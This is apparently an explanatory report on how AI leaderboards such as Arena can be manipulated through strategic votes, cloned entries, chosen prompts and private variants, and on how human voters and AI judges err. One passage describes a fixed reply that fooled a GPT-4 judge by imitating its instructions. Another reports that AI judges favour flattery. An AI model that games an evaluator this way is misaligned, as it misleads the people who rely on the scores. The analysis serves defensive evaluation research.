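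*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), which grew out of work with Arena's developers, simulated attacks on 1.7 million past votes to estimate the effort needed to rig the ranking. Moving a leading model by one place usually took fewer than 1,000 dishonest votes. Raising the fifth-placed model to first took 3,127, and the simulated attacker had to send about 206,000 prompts to get that many chances to vote for it.

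Min and colleagues found a way to waste less of that effort. In the example above, someone who wants A to finish ahead of B can also vote whenever B meets C, choosing C even if B's answer is better. If this cuts B's win rate against C from 40% to 20%, B's average falls from 45% to 35%. C's average rises to 55%, still below A's. In their simulation, 20,000 votes of both kinds raised the chosen models about ten places on average, compared with about four when the attacker voted only on the chosen model's own pairings.

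Fleisig and colleagues call this strategic voting. They allowed up to 10,000 dishonest votes, about 10% of their dataset. When they calculated the best choice for every pairing, some models rose by as many as 20 places, and 23 of the 55 rose by more than ten. They also tried a simpler rule without calculation, voting for the favoured model if it was there and otherwise for the weaker of the two. This raised models by up to 15 places, but it lifted 15 models into the top five, compared with eight for the calculated votes. Gains of two or three places typically took fewer than 2,000 votes.

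These numbers are far larger than the two votes that Huang and colleagues needed. They searched a finished dataset for the most influential votes between two models that were already almost tied. An attacker has to use whichever pairings come up, and usually has a bigger gap to close.

### Defences against dishonest votes

Most defences try to make each vote harder to cast. If a site sets no limits, one account can send all 206,000 prompts. If it allows 100 prompts per account, the same attack needs 2,060 accounts, and if each account requires a verified email address or phone number, the attacker has to obtain those too. When *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* appeared, Arena already had bot detection and rate limits and was adding logins and reCAPTCHA, Google's test for telling people from bots. According to the paper, people may use the site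 differently once they are no longer anonymous, which would change the sample of prompts.

The checks did not stop all automated votes in 2024. In a test that October, Zhao and colleagues sent 100 automated queries to the live site and got a vote accepted. They voted only for ties, to avoid favouring any model.

A site can also look for voters whose choices differ from everyone else's, but honest voters often disagree too. Zhao and colleagues asked four computer science students to compare answers to open-ended questions, such as how to improve the education system. The students agreed very little, even with clear criteria and unlimited time. A vote that looks wrong might therefore come from a cheat, someone who didn't read the answers, or someone with different taste.

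Careless votes can distort the ranking too. When Zhao and colleagues replaced 10% of a dataset's votes with random ones, two of their three test models moved by five places, one up and one down. Nobody knows how many of Arena's voters are careless. Checking a user's whole voting record should identify them better than checking single votes, because people who disagree about individual answers tend to agree more about which models are better overall.

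Hostile voters can try to make their other votes look normal by following the published ranking. One proposed countermeasure is to publish slightly altered scores, so that voters who rely on them can be detected. Larger alterations catch more cheats but make the published ranking less accurate for everyone else.

Min and colleagues tried discarding any vote that went against a confident prediction. At the strictest setting, which discarded a vote if the loser had been more than 70% likely to win, their better attacks still moved a model up six or seven places. Such a filter would probably have removed the two odd votes in Huang and colleagues' data, but it also removes honest upsets. That would make it harder for an underrated model to rise, since its surprising wins are the evidence that its score is too low.

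Fleisig and colleagues suggest looking for voters whose choices always help the same model, even in pairings where it doesn't appear, because an honest voter's choices should sometimes help it and sometimes hurt it. They also suggest stopping people from viewing many pairings without voting, since this lets a cheat wait for the useful ones. Both measures work better with verified accounts, but neither would easily catch a large group whose members each cast a few dishonest votes.

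### Adding models to the ranking

Strategic nomination changes which models compete, while voters' preferences stay the same. If someone in the example enters ten copies of C instead of one, and all the models still meet equally often, A's average rises to about 68% and B's falls to about 41%. Each copy of C averages about 49%, so B, which was level with A before any copy of C was entered, is now last of the twelve models.

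Fleisig and colleagues simulated this by adding up to ten copies of whichever model most helped the one they wanted to promote. The largest gain was 15 places, from 19th to fourth, but gains of one to seven places were more typical. This differs from a developer entering clones or private variants of its own model, because the copied model can belong to anyone.

The obvious defence is to refuse large numbers of near-identical models. Fleisig and colleagues also tested a change to the scoring, borrowed from elections in Nauru. Nauru uses a variant of the Borda count called the Dowdall system, or harmonic Borda count, in which a voter's first choice gets one point, the second gets half a point, the third gets a third of a point, and so on. Strategic voting and strategic nomination seem much less effective there than in Kiribati, where researchers have documented both and some elections have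 used the ordinary Borda count.

Suppose a voter ranks A first and B second, then ranks ten new candidates between them. A's lead over B on that ballot grows from 1 point to 11 under the ordinary Borda count, but only from 0.5 to about 0.92 under the harmonic count, where it can never exceed 1 however many candidates are added.

Arena's voters compare two answers at a time and never rank every model, so the harmonic count doesn't transfer directly. Fleisig and colleagues instead ranked the models by win rate and gave more weight to wins by those near the top. The model in position $r$ gets the weight

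$$w = (1 - \beta) + \frac{\beta}{r}$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the change. At 0 the ranking is the usual one, and at 1 a win by the tenth-placed model counts for a tenth as much as a win by the leader. The table shows how far a model could climb through strategic nomination at each setting, and how much the reweighting itself disturbed the original order. The last column converts the paper's rank correlations into the share of pairs of models that swap places.

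| $\beta$ | Average best gain (places) | Largest gain (places) | Pairs of models that swap order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.74 | 15 | 0% |
| 0.25 | 2.74 | 14 | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 2.63 | 10 | 1.3% |
| 0.75 | 2.81 | 8 | 2.7% |
| 1 | 4.39 | 12 | 7.4% |

Fleisig and colleagues prefer 0.75, which nearly halves the largest gain. But it slightly raises the average gain, so small boosts remain about as easy as before. The full harmonic version makes the average clearly worse. 0.5 looks to me like about as good a compromise as 0.75, but the differences in the averages are small and come from one dataset. Fleisig and colleagues did not test whether the reweighting also reduces strategic voting.

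### Honest votes on chosen prompts

In strategic prompting, a model's supporters raise its score by choosing prompts it handles well. They don't need false votes or extra models. If the model is unusually good at Hungarian, they can write all their prompts in Hungarian and vote sincerely for the better answer, even without knowing which model wrote it. The model will win more often than it would on an ordinary mix of prompts, and its overall score will rise.

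To test this, Fleisig and colleagues found the language in which each model ranked highest and added up to 10,000 results in that language. Models rose by up to 15 places. Reka Core went from 33rd to 18th with added Hungarian prompts, and Llama 3.1 8B went from 38th to 23rd with Croatian ones. Adding as few as 500 prompts shifted some ranks.

A sudden flood of Hungarian prompts would be easy to notice, but language was only a convenient way to sort the prompts. Sorting them instead by whether they involved mathematics, creativity, specialist knowledge or complexity gave gains of up to 14 places. Honest votes would have the same effect if, for example, a popular Croatian teacher recommended Arena to her students.

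Fleisig and colleagues propose sorting prompts into groups and giving each group equal weight, so that adding Hungarian prompts would not increase Hungarian's share of the ranking. Someone would still have to define the groups. If Hungarian and English counted equally, the ranking would no longer reflect how often people use each language, and a group with few honest votes might become easier to rig. Fleisig and colleagues also sketch a version of the Bradley–Terry model in which each additional similar comparison counts for less, but they have not tested it on data.

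| Strategy | What the attacker changes | Largest gain in the simulations | Main defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic voting | Votes, including those on other models | 20 places | Verified accounts, limits and checks on voting records |
| Strategic nomination | Which models are in the ranking | 15 places | Limits on similar models; harmonic reweighting |
| Strategic prompting | Which prompts people vote on | 15 places | Equal weight for each group of prompts |
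| Nomination and prompting together | Both the models and the prompts | 45 places | Both of the defences above |

The 45-place gain, on a list of 55 models, was unusual, and only nine models gained more than ten places from the combined attack. For voting and nomination, the models that gained most tended to have many others scoring just above them, so a small rise in score moved them past several at once.

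### How much this applies to the live site

All the results on changes in rank come from simulations on past votes. For ethical reasons, Fleisig and colleagues did not try to move any model on Arena's live rankings, so they did not test whether thousands of votes would get past its defences. Their voting results also assume that the attacker can recognise the models, but in their tests this was much less reliable for proprietary models than for open ones. The nomination results assume that Arena would accept ten copies of a model and collect a full set of votes on each.

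The number of votes in a ranking also affects how many it takes to rig it. Some of Arena's specialised rankings, such as those for code and search, have roughly as many votes as the dataset in the simulations, but the main text ranking has more than 5 million. When Fleisig and colleagues varied their dataset from a quarter of its size to double, manipulating the same percentage of votes produced about the same gain. If that pattern continues, an attack that took 10,000 votes in the simulation would take around 500,000 on the main ranking, and a gain of two or three places would take up to 100,000 instead of 2,000. These estimates extrapolate far beyond the largest dataset they tried, which had about 200,000 votes and included reused ones.

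In January 2025 Arena said that it knew of no attempts to manipulate its leaderboard. That is mildly reassuring, but a successful attempt would have looked much like ordinary voting, and the rankings have since become more valuable to developers.

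## Do human voters and AI judges pick the correct answer?

An honest voter can still choose a wrong answer, as the person with the cold might. To measure how often this happens, researchers need votes on questions whose answers they can check. Most Arena prompts have no single right answer, but many of the mathematics questions do.

### Votes on mathematics questions

*Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analyses about 136,000 Arena votes from April to July 2025. Arena had labelled 8,035 of the prompts as mathematics, and GPT-5.2 picked out 2,773 that had a definite answer. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash then each judged whether the two responses to a prompt were correct. Jung and colleagues kept the 2,143 cases where the two models agreed.

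In 23% of those cases, or roughly 490, one response was right and the other was wrong. Voters chose the right one 74% of the time, much better than chance. The other 26% probably includes some ties as well as votes for the wrong answer, since Jung and colleagues counted ties elsewhere in the same analysis. Voters' mistakes tended to involve complicated formulas or precise calculations, such as discount rates, taxes and square roots.

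The 74% depends on AI grading that no person checked. If both AI models made the same mistake, a voter who got the question right would count as wrong. But dropping the 630 cases where the models disagreed probably removed some of the hardest problems, where voters may do worse.

Both responses were correct in 67% of cases, and voters still picked a winner in 56% of those. Voters therefore cast roughly 800 votes for one correct answer over another, compared with about 365 for a correct answer over a wrong one. All of these votes count equally towards the ranking.

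A simple example shows how much accuracy can affect the scores. Suppose two models are equally pleasant to read, but A gets every question right and B gets 90% right. They split the votes on the questions they both get right, and A wins 74% of the votes on the questions B gets wrong. A then wins 52.4% of the votes overall, a lead of about 17 points on the Elo scale, or slightly more if some of the other 26% were ties. That could be worth several places among the closely matched models at the top of Arena's text ranking, but a modest difference in style could cancel it out.

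Accuracy seems to matter more for some kinds of work. None of the eight Claude models in the data ranked in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for processing and analysing data. When Jung and colleagues asked a language model to explain their wins in that category, its answers repeatedly cited precision with structured data. This is only the model's guess about why people voted as they did, but it fits the task, since users can often see when a total in a spreadsheet is wrong.

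### Smaller checks on votes

For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran a version of the site for models that search the web and collected over 12,000 votes in seven weeks. To check that people weren't voting at random, they had three experts judge 100 of the comparisons. Leaving out ties, the experts agreed with the users 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if votes were random. With so few comparisons, the true figure could easily be nine points higher or lower.

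This did not test correctness. Miroyan and colleagues stress that only the person who wrote a prompt knows exactly what they wanted, so an expert and a user can disagree without either being mistaken. For example, an expert might prefer a thorough comparison of ten laptops when the user just wanted to be told which one to buy.

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, fact-checked 50 random PRISM conversations by hand, spending up to 30 minutes on each factual claim. Only 12 responses contained factual claims, and nine of those had at least one error. Most errors were plausible, such as a slightly wrong number or an invented book attributed to a real author. In two cases the user picked the option with the most mistakes.

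Two conversations are far too few to estimate a rate, but they illustrate how much the result depends on the voter. One user, an expert on Italian comics, kept testing the model until it made something up. Another asked whether COVID vaccines were safe and dismissed the accurate replies as propaganda. In the accompanying survey, 49% of the 1,500 respondents asked for truthfulness, more than asked for anything else, but people who want the truth can still vote against it if they don't recognise it.

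Surge AI reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them, a much harsher figure. Surge sells human evaluation, so it has a commercial interest in showing that free votes are bad, and it doesn't explain how it chose the votes or who judged them. But one of its examples is easy to verify. The winning answer treated a 9-inch round cake pan as equal in size to a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, which has nearly twice the area.

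### Length, citations and tone

When both answers are correct, voters have to choose on something other than correctness. Jung and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to label the style of the maths responses and found that no single style dominated. Half of the winning answers were concise, 48% were elaborate, with more context than necessary, and 39% had a clear structure such as steps or tables. Some votes may be arbitrary, since the dataset has over 1,000 prompts that are just greetings, such as "hi there", and users picked a winner in 79% of them.

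Across larger samples, longer answers tend to win. Miroyan and colleagues found this in Search Arena, although the association was less than half as strong when people wanted to look up a single fact. Answers with more citations also did better. The researchers used a language model to compare claims with the cited pages in about 800 conversations. Irrelevant citations helped almost as much as supporting ones, with weights of 0.27 and 0.29 in their statistical model. Citations that contradicted the claim had no clear effect.

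Confidence is harder to count than citations or bold text. Surge blames it for the cake-pan vote, but that is Surge's interpretation of one example. There is better evidence on tone. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had people compare two versions of the same answer, one of them rewritten to flatter the user. People chose the flattering version only about half the time. The flattery was fairly blatant, though, with effusive praise for an "insightful question", and people might choose a subtler compliment more often.

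### How style control works

Style control tries to estimate how two models would compare if their answers looked alike. LMSYS introduced it to Chatbot Arena in 2024, and Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, use a similar method. It takes the Bradley–Terry model and adds a term for the difference in style:

$$P(\text{A wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma\Delta)}}$$

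$\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the two models' scores. $\Delta$ is how much more of a feature, such as bold text, A's answer has than B's, and $\gamma$ is the weight that best fits the votes. With several features, each has its own $\gamma$ and $\Delta$. Zilinskas and colleagues measure the differences in standard deviations, so $\Delta = 1$ means a gap of typical size.

Suppose A's score is 0.155 above B's and the weight on formatting is 0.25.

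| Formatting of the two answers | Score gap plus style term | A's expected wins |
|---|---|---|
| A uses more ($\Delta = 1$) | 0.155 + 0.25 = 0.405 | 60% |
| Both use the same amount ($\Delta = 0$) | 0.155 | 54% |
| B uses more ($\Delta = -1$) | 0.155 − 0.25 = −0.095 | 48% |

If A nearly always uses more formatting, it will win about 60% of its matches with B, and an ordinary ranking will put it about 70 points ahead. Style control ranks the models by the middle row, which reduces the lead to 27 points. It can estimate that row because each model's formatting varies from answer to answer and the weight comes from votes on all the models together.

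The method can only adjust for features that someone has measured, and it doesn't show why a feature is associated with winning. If careful answers use more headings, the weight on headings will include some of the effect of being careful.

### What 137,000 French votes show

The French government runs a voting site called Compar:IA, which works much like Arena. Zilinskas, who works for Compar:IA, and two colleagues at Université Paris Dauphine-PSL analysed 137,293 French-language votes, leaving out ties. They reconstructed the text on screen when each person voted, because 11% of the conversations continued after the vote.

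The table shows how much the odds of winning rose when an answer had one standard deviation more of a feature than its rival, after accounting for which models wrote the answers. The last column comes from a slightly smaller set of 127,092 votes.

| Feature | Tested alone | With the other formatting features | With length and language as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
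| Headings | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% (not significant) |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% (not significant) | +2.4% |
| Length | – | – | +8.3% |
| Variety of vocabulary | – | – | +16.8% |

These are changes in odds, so the effects are smaller than they sound. A 19% increase turns an even match into a 54% chance of winning. The figures also shrink from left to right because long answers tend to have more headings, lists and bold text, and the model splits the effect among length and each kind of formatting. So the small figure for lists doesn't mean that voters ignore lists.

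Bold text and varied vocabulary were the most robust predictors. Zilinskas and colleagues measured variety as the share of different words within a moving window of 50 words, which hardly depends on the answer's length. Variety may partly reflect substance, since an answer that covers more specific points needs more specific words. One standard deviation of extra length went with 45% higher odds among shorter answers but only 6% among longer ones.

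The 11% for bold text is about 18 Elo points, close to the lead A got by answering every maths question correctly when B got a tenth of them wrong. The comparison is loose, because it combines two sites and the 11% is an association rather than the effect of adding bold text. Still, differences in presentation and sizeable differences in accuracy can plausibly move a model's score by similar amounts.

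Bold text also mattered less in longer conversations. In the formatting-only analysis, one standard deviation more bold text went with 30% higher odds of winning when people voted after a single exchange, and 7% higher odds after two or more. Perhaps people rely less on appearance once they have seen how a model handles a follow-up question. But users decide whether to continue, so the two groups may differ in other ways.

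Adjusting for style changed some models' rankings a lot. When only formatting was adjusted for, Mistral Large 2512 fell from third to 24th and GPT-5.3 rose from 45th to 27th. When length and language were included too, 36 of the 116 models moved by at least ten places. GPT-5.3 moved even further on Compar:IA's live site, which applies style control by default. On 27 July 2026, it ranked first with style control and 47th without it.

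Zilinskas and colleagues point out that already thinking GPT-5.3 is the best model is not independent evidence that putting it first corrects the ranking. For a better test, they compared the rankings with seven capability benchmarks. A correlation of 1 would mean that a benchmark and the votes put the models in the same order, and 0 would mean no relationship.

| Benchmark | Models compared | Raw votes | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for formatting, length and language |
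|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index (many benchmarks combined) | 38 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| GPQA Diamond (expert-level science) | 32 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 13 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| LiveBench (mixed tasks) | 17 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 10 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 12 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
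| Aider Polyglot (programming) | 10 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.54 |

Adjusting for formatting slightly lowered the ranking's correlation with all seven benchmarks, but each change was small enough to be chance. The fuller adjustment did worse on six benchmarks and better only on Aider Polyglot, which had ten models in the comparison. So there is no good evidence that style control made the ranking a better guide to capability, and only weak evidence that it made it a worse one. GPT-5.3 is missing from the comparison with the Epoch index, as is Mistral Medium 2508, which dropped from second to 28th on the live site. That comparison therefore can't show whether the largest moves improved the ranking.

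The raw ranking did reasonably well on the two benchmarks with the most models. Votes can be wrong fairly often and still put models in roughly the right order, because some mistakes cancel out and stronger models tend to be both more accurate and better liked. This makes votes more useful for telling a strong model from a weak one than for separating the leaders, where a shared preference for bold text could matter more than a small difference in accuracy.

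### Whether clear formatting is a bias

Surge treats bold text, bullet points and emoji as tricks for getting votes from people who aren't reading. Some evidence supports this. The clearest case is the citations in Search Arena, since an irrelevant source only makes an answer look researched. If most formatting worked the same way, removing its influence would make a ranking fairer.

But formatting can also make an answer better. In the cold-medicine example, Answer A would be safer with "Don't take it yet" in bold at the top, because a feverish reader would be less likely to miss it. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a review of 103 studies with over 12,000 participants, which found that headings, emphasis and similar cues helped people remember and apply what they read. Those studies tested learning materials, not choices between two chatbots, but clear layout probably helps readers of chatbot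 answers too.

The link between formatting and wins in the French votes also varies by task, in a way that makes some sense. Code blocks went with more wins on programming prompts and fewer on writing prompts. Bold text went with more wins when people asked for an explanation or advice, but showed no clear benefit in translations, where there is usually no reason to emphasise anything. Voters who just liked the look of formatting would presumably reward it on every task. Zilinskas and colleagues sorted the prompts with simple keyword rules that they hadn't validated, so this is only suggestive.

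Models that voters prefer also tend to use more formatting, with a correlation of 0.60. This could be because better models write better-organised answers, or equally because voters favour formatting itself.

Zilinskas and colleagues want sites to settle the question by randomly varying the formatting of otherwise identical answers. Bharadwaj and colleagues ran a similar test on a small scale. They had a language model rewrite answers to 100 Chatbot Arena questions as lists, and human raters strongly preferred the lists. This suggests that layout can change people's choices even when the content stays nearly the same, but it doesn't show that the raters were wrong to prefer the lists. Finding that out would require testing whether people who read the lists understood or remembered more.

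Until then, the two rankings are best used for different purposes. Someone choosing a chatbot to read every day will see its formatting, so they should probably look at the ranking based on raw votes. The adjusted ranking is more useful to a company that extracts facts from a model's answers and displays them in its own layout. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both, which also shows how much a model's rank depends on presentation.

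### AI judges and length

An AI judge is a language model that compares or grades answers in place of people. It is cheap and fast, and boredom doesn't affect its judgments. But its judgments are biased toward certain styles, and researchers have been trying to correct for this for years.

AlpacaEval, an early and popular example, gave a model 805 instructions and had an AI judge compare each response with one from a fixed reference model. The judge favoured long responses, so developers could raise their scores by making their models wordier. In 2024 Dubois and colleagues released length-controlled AlpacaEval, which used a regression to estimate how often each model would have won if its responses had been as long as the reference model's. Length control raised AlpacaEval's correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking from 0.94 to 0.98. LMSYS later adapted the idea for style control.

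Later that year, *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, by Zheng, Pang and colleagues, showed that a "null model" could beat the benchmark by giving the same reply to every instruction. The reply answered none of them. It imitated the layout of the judge's own instructions, which confused the judge about what it was comparing, and it won 86.5% of the length-controlled comparisons. The judge was a 2023 version of GPT-4, and newer versions may be harder to fool this way. But the correlation of 0.98 among ordinary models had not shown that the judge could recognise an answer.

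### Where AI judges and people disagree

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested for everyday biases rather than attacks. They chose five features common in AI-written text: extra length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, they had GPT-4o rewrite answers to 100 questions to exaggerate it. They then had GPT-4o rewrite the results to undo the exaggeration, so that both versions were its rewrites. In one example about the benefits of exercise, the plain version says it helps with blood pressure, and the jargon version says it "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis".

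Three people compared each pair, and the majority decided which version was better. Bharadwaj and colleagues then ran the same comparisons with four reward models and three AI judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet).

The reward models disagreed with the human majority in about 39% of comparisons overall. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed more than half the time, which is worse than random guessing. For lists, they disagreed only about 15% of the time, because people also favored the lists.

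The AI judges' choices differed most from people's on length and vagueness. The judges also chose the flattering version about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. The reward models chose flattery about as often as people did, but in roughly 40% of cases they disagreed with people about which flattering answers were better.

Some of the reward models' preferences seem to come from exaggerating patterns in their training data. In a sample of that data, when only one of two answers contained jargon, people chose that answer just 54% of the time. They may have liked it for other reasons, since experts tend to use technical terms. A reward model that learns to treat jargon as a sign of quality will give an answer a higher score even when rewriting has added nothing but jargon.

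Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct this by adding training examples in which the answer with the exaggerated feature was always the worse one. The reward models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Most of the improvement was in vagueness and jargon, while disagreement over lists and flattery rose by four or five points. The extra training helped where it removed a bias that people don't share. But the models had not overrated lists or flattery to begin with, so the training overcorrected and penalised even the lists that people find useful.

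The tests used short English conversations, and the three AI judges date from 2024 and early 2025, so the exact figures may not apply to current judges. In addition, the human ratings measure preference. If a rater chose a vague answer that happened to be right over a specific one that was wrong, a judge that agreed with the rater would count as accurate.

### AutoEval's predictions of votes

Arena has trained its own AI judge, a reward model, on millions of past comparisons. It uses the model in AutoEval, the system behind the provisional ratings it introduced in July 2026. Arena says its reward model for text predicts people's choices 8–10% more accurately than general-purpose judges such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

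That improvement is useful if the aim is to predict votes, and it is plausible, since the general-purpose judges were not trained on Arena's voters. But a reward model that predicts votes better will also predict voters' mistakes better. In Jung and colleagues' maths data, a judge that always picked the right answer would match only 74% of the votes in cases where one answer was right and the other wrong. To match more, a judge has to agree with voters in some cases where they didn't choose the right answer.

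If voters favour answers with irrelevant citations, a reward model trained on their votes can learn to favour them too, and its ranking will agree with theirs. A high correlation between the two rankings would show that AutoEval had learned what voters like, but not whether the voters were right, because the votes are the only thing it is compared with. A reward model trained on past votes may also score new models wrongly if they answer in a style that people haven't voted on before.

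Arena's researchers have long tested correctness separately from human preference. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark for reward models that has two parts, one based on human preferences and the other on answers that can be checked. According to LMArena, the second part has 2,555 prompts with 32 responses each, and every response is marked right or wrong. A reward model could do well on the first part by predicting what people like and still do badly on the second.

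Testing AutoEval on questions like these would show much more about whether it picks correct answers than its agreement with past votes does. The most useful questions would be those where voters preferred the wrong answer, because a reward model that had only learned to imitate voters would tend to prefer it too.

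## How have developers raised their rank without a better model?

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download. In the launch post, which Willison reproduced, Meta cited "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena", which was not the version people could download. That score was enough for second place, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*.

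The experimental and downloadable versions behaved quite differently. Arena, which was about to rename itself LMArena, published over 2,000 of the experimental version's matches. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes that version's answers as longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. Arena then added the downloadable version to the ranking, where it came 32nd, according to a user's post in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. Several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ranked above it.

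Meta had labelled its entry "experimental", and heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that Arena did not specifically forbid customised versions. But Meta did not mention that the score did not apply to the free model. It told The Verge that it experiments with all kinds of versions and that this one was optimised for chat, an answer heise considered somewhat evasive. Arena replied that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised to suit human preferences, and promised to update its rules.

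Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had run different versions of the model on different tests to get higher scores. He was talking about benchmarks in general, not just Arena. If each test gets its own version, no single model has all the advertised scores.

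### Meta's 27 private variants

Researchers from the AI developer Cohere, several universities and the Allen Institute for AI published *The Leaderboard Illusion* later that April. They combined records of about two million Arena matches, covering 243 models from 42 developers, with 5,800 matches they collected from the site between January and March 2025.

The researchers used the collected matches to look for private variants, which appear on the site under codenames. They asked each unknown model who had made it and attributed it to whichever developer it consistently named. This works fairly well, but some of Arena's own experimental systems, which pass prompts to other companies' models, answered that they were ChatGPT, so the researchers had to reassign them.

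The researchers counted 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google on Arena's main site. Meta had another 16 on the ranking for questions about images, for a total of 43. The period included the run-up to Llama 4, so Meta may not usually test that much more than its rivals. The researchers found no private variants from academic labs and concluded that Arena had told only some developers about the option to test privately.

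LMArena disputes this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. The company says that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had capacity for. It adds that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. The researchers say that Cohere had never tested privately before then and submitted its variants on the main site as part of the study.

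Both accounts could be true if the rule allowed every developer many variants at once but only some developers knew this. In its reply, LMArena promised to state this explicitly in a future policy, which suggests that the earlier wording was not very clear.

### How luck alone raises the best score

Suppose a developer enters ten identical copies of a model under different codenames. Each copy's score is its true quality plus an error from the limited number of votes, and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of ten such errors averages 1.54 standard deviations above zero, so the top copy will, on average, score about 15 points above its true quality.

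The size of the error depends on the number of votes. For a model facing evenly matched opponents, the standard deviation is roughly

$$\sigma_{\text{noise}} \approx \frac{347}{\sqrt{n}}$$

in Arena points, where $n$ is the number of votes on that model. An error of 10 points corresponds to about 1,200 votes, and 3,000 votes reduce it to 6.3.

The researchers tried a small version of this on the live site. They submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B without telling LMArena that they were identical. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models in between. LMArena correctly objected that the gap was statistical noise, since the scores' confidence intervals extended about 20 points either way and overlapped. But a developer can exploit that noise by entering several copies and keeping the highest score.

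The study and LMArena agree fairly closely about how much identical copies can gain. For fifty copies with 3,000 votes each, the study's formula, $\sigma_{\text{noise}}\sqrt{2\ln N}$ for $N$ copies, gives 17.7 points. The formula overestimates the gain for small numbers of copies, and the exact average is about 14. LMArena's analysis gives about 11.

### Why a 100-point gain needs different variants

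*The Leaderboard Illusion* puts the gain from testing ten variants at about 100 points in one summary, but its main text gives about 50 points for twenty. The larger figure comes from a simulation. LMArena objects that the researchers drew the simulated scores from bell curves whose width they chose arbitrarily, so the result reflected their choice and not anything measured on the site.

That objection is right about the 100 points. The scores would need a standard deviation of about 65 points for the best of ten to be 100 points above the average. At 3,000 votes, noise has a standard deviation of only 6.3 points, so nearly all the variation would have to come from real differences between the variants. The best of the ten would typically be 200 points above the worst and beat it about three times in four. It is hard to believe that ten candidates for the same release would differ that much.

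The 50-point figure is more plausible. It requires a standard deviation of about 27, and developers do finish training with several candidates that are good at different things. The researchers also submitted two versions of Aya Vision 32B, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models ranked between them. That 38-point gap is consistent with such a spread, but it comes from only one pair, and part of it may be noise.

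The table compares identical copies with variants whose true quality has a standard deviation of 25 points. In both cases vote noise has a standard deviation of 10.

| Variants tested | Identical copies: apparent gain, all luck | Different variants: apparent gain | Of which real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 15 | 13 |
| 10 | 15 | 41 | 36 |
| 20 | 19 | 50 | 43 |
| 50 | 22 | 61 | 52 |

When the variants really differ, most of the gain is real, meaning the chosen variant would keep winning more votes. The researchers call the whole gain a bias and warn that it never disappears, however many votes come in. LMArena says that any substantial gain must come from a better model, and that helping developers find their best model is good.

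LMArena has the stronger argument about the statistics, but a "better" model here means one that Arena's voters like more, and the experimental Maverick was better in that sense too. Testing many variants also gives a developer more chances to find one that suits those voters. A rival whose models are slightly stronger on average can rank lower if it submits only one, so the ranking partly measures how much each company tested.

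### Who gets the prompts and votes

Developers also get data from each match. A company that runs its own model for Arena receives every prompt users send to the model, while a developer whose model runs on someone else's servers may have to request the data and get only 20% of it. Entering more variants brings in more prompts. Cohere's share rose from 5.9% to 19.4% when it went from one variant to three.

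The researchers estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%. All 83 open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public, together received 29.7%, and another 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%. LMArena complained that an 8.8% figure for open models left out well-known ones such as Llama and Gemma, and put the share at 40.9%. The study's two open groups add up to 38.6%, so the disagreement is mostly about which models to call open.

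Arena also shows some models much more often than others. On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI appeared in about 34% of the matches the researchers collected, compared with 3.3% for the developer Reka. These peaks come from only 100 to 200 matches a day, and picking the highest of many noisy figures inflates the peaks of developers with many models. But noise could hardly explain a tenfold gap. LMArena says it deliberately shows the best models more often to give users a better experience. That is reasonable for a free chatbot site, but it gives more data to the companies already at the top.

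Old prompts can help a developer prepare for new ones. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

### The ArenaHard experiment

To test how much this data might help, the researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model for the same amount of time, varying only the share of training material that came from Arena matches. They then used GPT-4o to compare each copy's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users. As an outside check, they also tested the copies on MMLU, the multiple-choice test.

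| Share of training data from Arena | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

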